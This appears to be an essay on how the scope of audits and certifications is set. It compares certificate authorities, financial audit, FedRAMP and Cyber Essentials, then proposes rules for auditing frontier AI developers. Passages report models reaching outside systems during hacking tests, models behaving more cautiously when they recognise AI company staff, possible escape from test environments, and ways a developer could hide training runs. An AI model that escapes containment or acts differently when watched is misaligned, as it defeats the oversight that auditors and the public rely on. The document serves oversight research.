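A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital certificate, a small file unrelated to ISO. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. An authority holds a few root certificates that browsers trust. It uses the roots to sign intermediate certificates, and the intermediates to sign certificates for websites. Whoever controls an intermediate can usually create a valid certificate for any website, including a bank's, and an impostor can use it to pose as the bank. An audit that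 covers nine of ten intermediates therefore provides little assurance, because misuse of the tenth could do as much damage as misuse of any other.

Symantec, once a major certificate authority, let four partner companies issue website certificates under its intermediate certificates. In January 2017, a post on a public mailing list pointed out some odd certificates. According to *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of findings by Firefox maker Mozilla, investigators confirmed that the Korean partner CrossCert had wrongly issued 127 certificates.

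Symantec said it had supervised its partners mainly by reading their audits. One partner, CrossCert, had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, so the audit did not cover all the Symantec roots that CrossCert could issue certificates under. Symantec did not notice until 2017. Another partner, Certisur, had not been audited against the industry's rules for website certificates in any year since those audits became compulsory. A third, Certsuperior, used an unlicensed auditor until 2016. Only Certisign's audits were mostly in order.

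Other systems went without a proper audit. Symantec ran two intermediates for the Japanese phone company NTT DoCoMo but left them out of its own audit because it had grouped them with intermediates that customers ran themselves. No audit covered the infrastructure behind the DoCoMo intermediates until 2015–16. Symantec also knew that the bank UniCredit was running an intermediate without a proper audit. In 2016, none of the gaps in these partners' and customers' audits led to a qualification in Symantec's own audit reports. Symantec split that year's audits into two periods, and most of the criticisms applied to the first. Mozilla suspected that it did this to avoid a critical report on the whole year.

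Browsers lost trust in Symantec only partly because of its partners. Symantec's own staff had created test certificates for domains it did not own, including Google's. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) describes "a continuing pattern of issues". But the new complaint in 2017 was that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without the necessary oversight, and had known for some time about their security problems. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, except those from a few independently run intermediates that had their own audits and that Google already knew about. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

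### How software checks the audit letters

Several browser makers now share a list of issuing certificates called the Common CA Database, or CCADB. CCADB (2025) sets out the duties of authorities, and CCADB's *Information for Auditors* explains how an auditor should use the list. The check works like this:

1. The authority enters each new intermediate in the database within seven days of creating it, and before anyone uses it to issue trusted certificates.
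2. The database shows which kinds of certificate the intermediate is technically capable of issuing.
3. The auditor downloads the list and filters it by authority and by capability. For an audit of website certificates, every intermediate that could issue one is in scope.
4. The auditor's letter gives the fingerprint of each certificate it covers, a 64-character code computed from the certificate file.
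5. Software searches the letter for every fingerprint that should be there and marks each certificate as found or missing.
6. If the auditor left a certificate out, the authority has to get a corrected letter. Otherwise it may have to revoke the certificate, or browsers may stop trusting it.

Under the third step, CCADB disregards an authority's claim that an intermediate has never issued website certificates and never will. This rules out the kind of argument Ticketmaster made about its chatbot, because an intruder who steals an intermediate's key can use it regardless of what its owner intended.

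The database also makes gaps in time and place harder to hide. The letter must name the physical locations that the auditor did and did not visit. Letters must keep listing a certificate until at least one has listed it after it expired or the authority revoked it. The database warns browser makers if one audit period does not directly follow the last.

The software finds omissions that people miss. CCADB reports that lists compiled by hand often left out in-scope certificates. The database also enforces deadlines. Mozilla Bugzilla's *D-Trust* (2026), a public incident report, records that the authority D-Trust received a notice from the database on 13 January that its audit letters were late, and the final letters came out two days later. Some failures have trivial causes, though. The CA/Browser Forum's *CCADB News CABF 50* lists unsearchable PDF files and stray line breaks among the common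 ones. It is also unclear whether the check has led authorities to issue fewer bad certificates, since browser makers tightened many other rules in the same years.

Authorities make most of the entries themselves, so the list is only partly outside their control. In September 2025 a participant on the database's mailing list asked whether any software checks the field that names who runs an intermediate (Ayer (2025), in *Reliability of "Subordinate CA Owner" Field*). The same information was at issue when Symantec's oversight failed. However, an authority would find it hard to hide its use of an undisclosed intermediate, because websites normally have to send the intermediate to every visiting browser.

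### Qualified opinions in financial audit

By default, the audit of a company's annual accounts covers the whole company, and directors cannot limit it to the most profitable divisions. Sometimes an auditor cannot get the evidence it needs, for instance because the managers of a foreign subsidiary will not open their books. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, the auditor's response then depends on how much the missing evidence could affect the accounts. If the possible error is material but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for possible errors in that part. If the error could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives no opinion or resigns.

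An auditor's qualification appears in the opinion itself, which is the part most investors read. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally will not accept a listed company's annual accounts if a limit on the auditor's work led the auditor to qualify the opinion or give none. In a SOC 2 report, by contrast, a supplier can be left out by the carve-out method, which is a normal choice and does not by itself lead to a qualification.

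American regulators let a company that has just bought another business leave it out of management's report on internal controls for up to a year, as long as the report identifies the business. This seems a sensible compromise when the company has had no time to check the new business, because the exclusion is disclosed and temporary.

These rules rely on a definition of the company. Enron, an American energy company, exploited that definition by moving assets and debts into separate legal entities that it left out of its accounts. Accounting practice at the time let a sponsor leave out such an entity if independent investors controlled it and had invested their own money in it, equal to at least 3% of its assets.

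Suppose an entity holds assets of $100 million, financed by $3 million from outside investors and $97 million of loans that the sponsor guarantees. If the assets lose $20 million in value, the outside investors lose their $3 million and the sponsor covers the other $17 million. The sponsor bears most of the risk, but its accounts would not include the entity's debts. At least one of Enron's entities did not have even 3% outside investment. Enron had to restate several years of accounts in November 2001 and went bankrupt in December.

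FIN 46, an interpretation issued in 2003 by the American accounting standard-setter, FASB, covered entities whose voting shares do not show who controls them. It required whoever would bear most of an entity's expected losses, or receive most of its expected gains, to include the entity in their accounts. In the example, that would be the sponsor.

Some banks got around this test too, by selling outside investors small notes designed to absorb most of a conduit's expected losses as the formula measured them. The banks remained exposed to much larger losses, and in the financial crisis such losses fell on them. In 2009 FASB replaced the calculation with a judgement about who has the power to direct the most important activities and who could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits. A judgement is harder to design around than a percentage, but honest accountants are more likely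 to disagree about it.

### FedRAMP's minimum scope

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing cloud services before federal agencies use them. It changed its scope rules largely because it thought assessments covered too much. FedRAMP's *RFC-0004 Boundary Policy*, a draft from January 2025, argues that checking systems of negligible risk may reduce security, because providers and assessors spread their effort too thinly. Providers also wanted clearer guidance. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Releases New Draft Authorization Boundary Guidance* (2025) reports that FedRAMP had issued two earlier drafts and finalised neither.

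FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include in its assessment everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The January draft would have covered only systems with a direct impact, and it named development environments and company email as examples of what might stay out. The next draft, *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), changed "directly" to "likely". The wider word is better. In 2020 intruders got into several federal agencies by tampering with the system that the software company SolarWinds used to build its updates, and a provider could easily have described that system as a development environment with no direct impact on federal data.

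The final rule looks weaker on suppliers than the second draft, which brought every relevant part of an unapproved supplier's service into scope. The final text requires the provider to document how and why it uses the supplier and what it does to reduce the risk. The provider still decides what belongs to the service, and an independent assessor examines the result. The January draft would also have had the assessor review connections to excluded systems to confirm that those systems posed little risk.

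A companion rule, FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026), requires a provider to publish a list of the services in scope, using the names it uses in its marketing. The list must be complete enough for a potential customer to tell which services are included and which are not without asking for confidential documents. If Larkfield sold to federal agencies, a buyer could look up its fraud checks by name to see whether they were in scope.

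These rules are too new to have a track record. They have applied to some new certifications since July 2026, and most existing ones have until at least 2027 to comply.

### Cyber Essentials and partial certificates

Cyber Essentials, the British scheme of five basic controls, covers the whole organisation by default. The current requirements, the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), allow a narrower scope only "if necessary", and only for a separately managed part of the organisation that a firewall or similar barrier divides from the rest. The applicant must justify the exclusion and agree the scope with its certifier before the assessment begins.

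A scope must include some user devices, such as laptops or phones, so Larkfield could not certify its payment servers alone. Since April 2026 the requirements have also explicitly required cloud services that hold an organisation's data to be in scope. If a supplier uses an account that belongs to the organisation, the account is in scope but the supplier's own computer is not. This rule would have covered the stolen login in the Target breach, but not the machine it may have been stolen from. The organisation must still confirm that any out-of-scope devices that interact with its data have the correct settings.

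IASME runs the scheme for the government and reviews it each year in the light of audits and breach investigations. Its *Important Update* (2026), which explains this year's changes, calls scope "a persistent challenge", especially in large organisations with complex structures. Applicants must now list every legal entity the certificate covers. According to CyberSmart's *Danzell Question Set Guide* (2026), the 300-character limit on scope descriptions has gone, and the certificate shows whether the scope is whole or partial.

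That label may have more effect than the longer description, because a buyer has to read only one word. In the earlier model of Larkfield's choices, Larkfield brought the staff network into scope once half of buyers read the scope statement. A one-word label could plausibly be read by that many buyers when a paragraph would not.

The "whole organisation" label is useful only if it covers what a buyer thinks it covers. Previously, a company in a larger group could get the label even if other companies in the group were not covered. URM Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Update 2026* explains that such a company can now get it only if it shares no networks, governance or senior signatory with the others. ISO 42001 has no such test, and under its definition an "organization" can be a single division.

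An older question set, in ICAEW's *Cyber Essentials Only Question Booklet*, asked applicants to name, in the description that appeared on the certificate, any excluded areas with internet access. Applicants must now describe what they have excluded and how they keep it separate, but IASME does not publish this, which seems to be a step backwards. Secrecy is reasonable because a public list of a company's unprotected networks would help intruders, but the buyer of a partially certified service again has to guess what was excluded.

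Losing the free insurance penalises partial certification even if no customer reads the scope, but the penalty is small. In the model, with 30% of buyers reading the scope, Larkfield earned 5.2 by certifying only its payment service and lost 3.2 by certifying everything. To make certifying everything the better choice, a reward for whole coverage would have to be worth more than 8.4, which is more than the badge itself is worth.

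IASME's audits also found companies narrowing the check within the scope. At the scheme's higher level, an assessor tests a random sample of devices, and a few companies whose sample failed updated only those machines and then passed. The assessor now retests those machines along with a new random sample, and a company that fails again also loses its basic certificate. If a fifth of a large company's other machines are still out of date, a new sample of ten has only about an 11% chance of including none of them.

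### Uncertified forests and plantations

A timber company could certify one well-run forest and clear another. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which runs a forest certification scheme, responded with a Policy for Association. It bars companies that work with the FSC from illegal logging, serious human rights violations and certain other practices anywhere in their business, including in uncertified forests. The FSC cut ties with Asia Pulp & Paper in 2007 over the company's destructive forestry. This shows the FSC will act on what happens outside a certificate, but such cases depend heavily on campaigners noticing the damage and complaining.

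The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil also requires a grower that certifies one plantation to set out a dated plan for certifying the others. Until then, the uncertified ones must meet a few basic conditions, such as not having replaced primary forest since November 2005. Larkfield would have needed such a plan for its research cluster. However, much of the evidence about uncertified plantations comes from the grower's own assessment, which is a weakness for sites the grower chose to certify last.

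### What AI would need to borrow these rules

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors of frontier developers examine the whole organisation, including models in internal use. That would make inclusion the default, as in financial audit. It also requires a rule for what counts as part of the developer. Without one, a developer could use Enron's method and keep its riskiest model out of the audit by training it in a joint venture or having a contractor run it.

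FASB's test would need to change before it could be used to set the scope of AI assurance. Basing the test on who bears the losses works in accounting because the danger to investors is that losses return to the sponsor. When an AI model breaks into another company's computers, much of the loss falls on the other company. A test for AI would work better if it were based on who controls the model's training and use, which is closer to the power part of the 2009 rule.

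The browser makers' rule on capability would also suit AI, since it would cover a model that its developer never intended to release, such as the research model in the Hugging Face intrusion. But nobody can read a model's hacking ability from its weights, the numbers that training produces, the way software can read a certificate's capabilities from its file. Assessors would need agreed tests for dangerous abilities, or a rough substitute such as the amount of computation used in training. FedRAMP's test would also be hard to adapt, because it is built around one kind of data. AI has no single equivalent, so the rule would have to name the harms to outsiders that bring a system into scope.

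Cyber Essentials lets an organisation leave out a part that is properly separated from the rest. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to show that an excluded model could not get out of its test environment or reach the certified products. PCI DSS has segmentation tests for networks, in which a tester plays the intruder, but the tester may be less skilled than the model at getting past the barriers. Until assessors can test this separation reliably, a developer's claim that a research model is isolated is a poor reason to exclude it.

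The public list may be the hardest device to copy. AI would need a register of models and training runs, kept by someone other than the developer, with an identifier for each. A fingerprint of the weights would work technically, but it changes whenever the developer adjusts the model, which may happen many times a week. Registering each major training run and linking later versions to it would be more practical. The larger problem is that the public can see a hidden intermediate certificate when a website uses it, but may never see any trace of an internal model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a developer allocates its computing power. Comparing those records with the register could reveal a large unlisted run, but would be less likely to reveal a small one.

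An exclusion carries a visible penalty only if reports follow a standard form, so that the exclusion appears as an exception, and a reader has the power to refuse the report. Browser makers have that power because a certificate authority's certificates are nearly worthless without their acceptance, and they have reason to use it because their users suffer if a bad certificate gets through. Large buyers are the closest equivalent in AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, which could include refusing reports that leave out internal models. That threat would be weaker than the browsers', because an agency that has built its work around one developer's model may be unable to switch. Websites could replace Symantec's certificates with a competitor's, and browsers still gave them months to do it.

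Minimum duties outside the scope would be easier to introduce, because they do not require a full audit of every research system. A developer could certify its chatbot first if it also secured the weights of its uncertified models, reported any escape from a test environment, and committed to a date for bringing those models into scope. The standard would have to contain those duties, and the certifier would need the authority to suspend the chatbot's certificate over an incident in an uncertified research cluster. Neither is in place at present. The certifier would also need a way to find out about such incidents. Campaigners can see from satellite photographs that a forest has been cleared, but AI has no equivalent.

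## How the scope of an AI certificate could be set and checked

ISO 42001 lets the developer choose the scope. Several groups have proposed ways of auditing AI companies that would take away at least part of that choice, and METR has started examining models that developers use only internally.

### Auditing the whole developer

Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal is the most detailed, want auditors to judge the company as a whole. They argue that an auditor can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company that runs it. In one version of this mistake, which they call "portfolio blindness", an auditor establishes that the public chatbot is well controlled but never learns about a riskier system elsewhere in the company. A frontier developer runs many systems at once, such as research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the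 public product.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. An auditor who tested only the public product could have found its filters working and learned nothing about the contractor chats.

A company can make the same mistake with security by protecting its public service well but leaving the machines that store its model weights exposed. A thief who takes the weights can then run the model without the public service's filters.

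Since few audits could examine everything closely, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Both the audit's scope and the auditor's access increase with each level.

| Level | Length | Systems in scope | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One | Several versions of the model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents; the company's own account of its training | Other systems, undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment |
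| AAL-2, moderate | Months | One or more, plus company practices | Some model internals; records of how the company allocates computing power; samples of logs; past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled, undisclosed training runs, careful fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Everything, by default | All models and training data; detailed accounts of computing power; continuous monitoring; any decision or process the auditor asks about | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
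| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible, but they hoped AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 with enough investment.

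Nobody could yet carry out an audit at the first level that includes every system by default. At AAL-1 the auditor examines a single system, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the findings reveal little about the rest of the company. A developer could therefore get an accurate AAL-1 report on the product with the fewest problems. AAL-2 reduces this problem, but the auditor still has to assume that the sampled areas are typical.

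But an audit's breadth and depth do not have to grow together. A developer could list all its systems and justify each exclusion long before an auditor can monitor every training run. That would combine the scope of AAL-3 with checks closer to AAL-2.

### Disclosure, retesting and the supply of assessors

In September 2026 several large AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do this or what independence requires. She warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement, and wants buyers to know what the evaluator examined and what it excluded.

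Her firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate. Stricter rules on who may assess would probably bring it business. Disclosing exclusions would make some of its clients' certificates look less impressive, so commercial interest is less likely to explain that part of her argument. Disclosure alone, however, would still let the developer choose the scope.

Desai also describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, which involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents, so a result is never more than about three months old. The repeated tests do less to limit the choice of which systems are covered, because a SOC 2 examination starts from management's own description of what it covers.

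The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, is more cautious about third-party assessment. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the main ways AI causes harm, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's hiring law, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

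An audit of a whole company can still be too narrow, because the auditor can examine every system and ask only about catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They leave out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. A rule about scope therefore has to specify the harms as well as the systems.

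A broader scope would also need more assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, and set out the previous government's plans to help it grow. The roadmap acknowledges that independent assessors make up a fairly small part of the market. Few of the 524 companies are likely to be able to audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues estimated that dedicated safety evaluators of frontier AI probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them.

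### What METR could see at Anthropic

Developers have already let outsiders look at some internal systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use inside their companies.

A review from October 2026 gives a better idea of what outside access achieves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of mid-July, and it covers an unreleased model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, read Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means models acting on aims their developers did not intend.

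Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they credited this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do worse, and less to safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which someone with only the public report could not have discovered.

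Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal report. If Anthropic had left a model out of that report, the reviewers would have had no good way to notice. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. But a reader cannot know whether the possibility of a veto made the reviewers more careful about what they wrote.

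Brundage and colleagues counted a similar review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first AAL-1 audits. The October 2026 review seems to belong at about the same level, since it relied as heavily on the company's own account.

Anthropic has since changed its terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the team has six members, with company laptops and office space. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, and METR may state publicly whether it finds the redactions justified.

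METR's first big study with deeper access was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on training and staffing. The study's duration and access look closer to AAL-2.

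The deeper access led to a disagreement. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Yet the public saw less of the evidence than in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster.

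This is unsurprising, since evaluators with better access see more confidential information. But METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A certificate could work the same way. The assessor may have to keep much of the evidence private, but can still publish a complete account of what it examined.

### Seven steps for setting the scope

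An outsider can already start checking a company's claim that "these are all our models", which is much simpler than the claim that "our models are safe". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI has run ahead of the science, and she is probably right about safety. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control.

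The procedure below, which nobody has tried in full, is built around that simpler claim. Parts of it come from published proposals, and the rest are inferences from rules in other fields.

| Step | Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | The developer lists its models, the computing power each uses, and what each is for | Extends the records that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see; the single list is inferred from the browser makers' database |
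| 2. Inclusion | Everything on the list is in scope | AAL-3 |
| 3. Exclusion | The developer publishes a reason, and the assessor tests that the system is isolated or has low capability | Brundage and colleagues for stating the reason; the test is inferred from PCI DSS and Cyber Essentials |
| 4. Statement | The assessor publishes the scope and exclusions in a standard form | Brundage and colleagues; Desai also wants exclusions made clear |
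| 5. Comparison | The assessor compares the inventory with records that other organisations keep | Brundage and colleagues for accounting of computing power; the use of outside records is inferred |
| 6. Reopening | Certain events reopen the assessment | Brundage and colleagues for the principle; the list of events is inferred |
| 7. Challenge | Outsiders can dispute the scope and get a public answer | Inferred from complaints about uncertified forests |

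The inventory would stay manageable if it listed major training runs, as in the register suggested earlier. But a model needs a separate entry for each use that has different safeguards or permissions. Anthropic's exchanges with contractors would then have had their own entry, marked as having no bioweapon filters.

In the second step, the assessor can check some systems more closely than others, but the assessor, not the developer, decides which. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they work, because important problems may emerge only partway through.

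The third step is the hardest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. An assessor who relied on the description of those tests would have wrongly believed that the models were isolated.

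The assessor therefore has to try to escape the test environment. The most capable models may be better at this than the assessor, so for now isolation should justify excluding only models of modest ability. A highly capable model also fails the low-capability test, so it would always be in scope.

Low capability is easiest to show when the system's design limits what it can do. Test scores are weaker evidence, because a model may behave differently during a test. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks and changed only who the models thought they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company staff more cautiously. Some older models revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones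 do not.

For the fifth step, Anthropic's incidents give some idea of how useful an outside request can be. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set the search had missed, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

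The company had to prepare records for an outsider, and doing so exposed a gap in its own list. METR did not find the missing transcripts itself, and nobody seems to have been hiding them. To catch a deliberate omission, the assessor would need records the developer does not write, such as invoices from its cloud provider or electricity bills for its data centres. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing power largely on trust, so comparing totals would be a modest improvement. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as a financial auditor would.

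The events in the sixth step could include a new model above a set size, the removal of a safeguard for any group of users, an excluded system gaining access to a network, and harm to an outsider. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically after material changes, but acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on which changes are material. An event should normally reopen only the entries it affects, because developers adjust their models so often that the assessment would otherwise never finish.

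Non-customers should also have the right to challenge, because Hugging Face was not relying on OpenAI's certificates when OpenAI's models broke in. A challenger would have to provide some evidence, and the assessor would publish an answer within a fixed time. The most useful challengers would probably be the developer's own staff, since outsiders seldom see internal models. Brundage and colleagues propose rewards and protected channels for whistleblowers, although mainly for the highest levels of assurance.

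### An invented developer

Suppose a developer called Ashcombe sells a business API and a consumer app. Its staff also use AI agents, its researchers train and test new models, and an old classifier sorts customer emails into folders.

| System | Share of computing power | Scope drawn by Ashcombe | Scope under the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business API | 20% | In | In |
| Consumer app | 30% | Out | In |
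| Internal agents | 10% | Out | In |
| Research models | 38% | Out | In |
| Old classifier | 2% | Out | Out |
| Total covered | | 20% | 98% |

Ashcombe's business customers ask about the API, so under ISO 42001 it proposes a scope of the API alone. The resulting certificate is accurate and covers a fifth of the company's computing power. Under the seven steps everything starts in scope, and Ashcombe asks to leave out the classifier. The assessor confirms that the program can only pick one of the twelve folders and that no other system depends on it. The published statement might read:

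> This certificate covers all of Ashcombe except an email classifier, which is excluded because it can only sort messages into folders. The assessor tested this in March. The business API, consumer app, internal agents and research models are in scope and account for 98% of computing power. The assessor did not fully examine two of the research models, because Ashcombe withheld their training data. The depth of the assessment is AAL-2.

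The sentence about withheld data matters as much as the exclusion, because without it Ashcombe could nominally include its research models while keeping the assessor from learning much about them.

The 98% figure can mislead because computing power is a poor measure of risk. The next table gives two invented guesses about where Ashcombe's risk lies. In the first, most of the risk comes from customers who misuse its products, and in the second, most comes from capable models acting on their own during internal work.

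| System | Share of computing power | Share of risk, if misuse is the main danger | Share of risk, if the models are the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business API | 20% | 45% | 10% |
| Consumer app | 30% | 45% | 5% |
| Internal agents | 10% | 5% | 35% |
| Research models | 38% | 5% | 50% |
| Old classifier | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| API-only scope covers | 20% | 45% | 10% |
| The procedure covers | 98% | 100% | 100% |

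The API-only certificate covers either more than twice or half as much risk as its 20% suggests, depending on which guess is right. The broad scope includes all the risk in both cases, so nobody has to know in advance where the risk is. That is the main argument for inclusion by default. But including a risk in scope does not guarantee that the assessor will find it or that Ashcombe will fix it.

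A system can be important even if it uses little computing power. Suppose the old classifier checked the API's answers for weapons instructions instead of sorting email. It would still use 2% of the computing power, but it would have to be in scope because the API's safety would depend on it. A weekend's hacking test on a research model could also be important, though it might use a tiny fraction of the year's total. Brundage and colleagues add that the computing power used in a model's initial training has become a worse guide to its abilities, because developers now get more out of later training and out of letting the model compute for longer before it answers. The percentage in a scope statement helps readers check whether something large is missing, but it does not measure safety.

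### Objections

*Small firms could not afford it.* Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, but even the cheapest AAL-1 audit is 6% for a start-up with $5 million. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market.

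However, a small firm usually has a short inventory. If it rents a model and sells one assistant, the assistant is nearly the whole scope, and a lighter method may be enough. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed such a method for single AI systems in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, with set interview questions and a report template. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found early signs that it works in both settings. This argument is weaker for a small firm that trains a dangerous specialised model, which should probably pay for a proper audit or find an insurer or government to pay.

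*Developers have secrets.* Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information, such as information about computing power, could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Ashcombe might reasonably refuse to tell competitors that it spends 38% of its computing power on research. The public statement could then give a range, such as "more than 95%", while the assessor sees the exact figures. Revealing that an unreleased model exists seems tolerable at least sometimes, since Anthropic has disclosed one that it does not plan to release.

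There will still be disputes about what to remove. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". METR's November assessment partly supports her, because information that would help a competitor is both commercially secret and, in Anthropic's view, possibly dangerous. Brundage and colleagues would send such disputes to arbitration. The list of exclusions should be the last thing an arbitrator allows a developer to remove, because readers cannot interpret the rest of the report without it.

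*A wide scope means shallow checks.* Suppose one of the four systems in scope has a serious flaw, each is equally likely to be the flawed one, and Ashcombe's assessor has 60 days. Every 15 days spent on a system halves the chance of missing a flaw there. If the assessor spends all 60 days on the API, the chance of finding a flaw there is 94%, but the overall chance is only 23% because the flaw has a one-in-four chance of being in the API. Spending 15 days on each system raises the overall chance to 50%. However, a customer who cares only about the API is worse off, because the chance of finding a flaw there falls from 94% to 50%.

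The result also depends on how long the assessor needs to learn how each system works. If that takes 15 days per system, the broad check finds nothing. So either the fee has to rise with the scope, or the assessor has to check fewer systems but do it properly. If the assessor checks fewer, it should choose which systems to examine closely and not tell Ashcombe in advance. This approach would find no more flaws on average than an API-only check, but it would give Ashcombe a reason to look after all four systems.

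The objection that a dishonest developer could hide a system is largely correct. Suppose Ashcombe uses 5 × 10²⁷ operations a year, and the assessor can match its inventory to outside records to within 2%. The unexplained 2% is 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold for a frontier model, so Ashcombe could hide a training run of about that size. The run would be discovered only if staff disclosed it or an outsider traced some harm back to Ashcombe.

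*The developer pays the assessor.* Brundage and colleagues would ban fees that depend on the result, but they accept that an auditor may still hope for more work. They suggest that the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry levy, but acknowledge little evidence about which works best. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it still depends on the company for access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors who work alongside a company's staff become their friends and find it harder to criticise them.

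Fixing the scope by rule would at least stop a friendly assessor from favouring a client by accepting a convenient scope. The assessor would keep some discretion, mainly over whether an excluded system really is isolated or has low capability. If the assessor has to publish how it tested this, a second assessor can repeat the test. Someone other than the developer should choose the second assessor.
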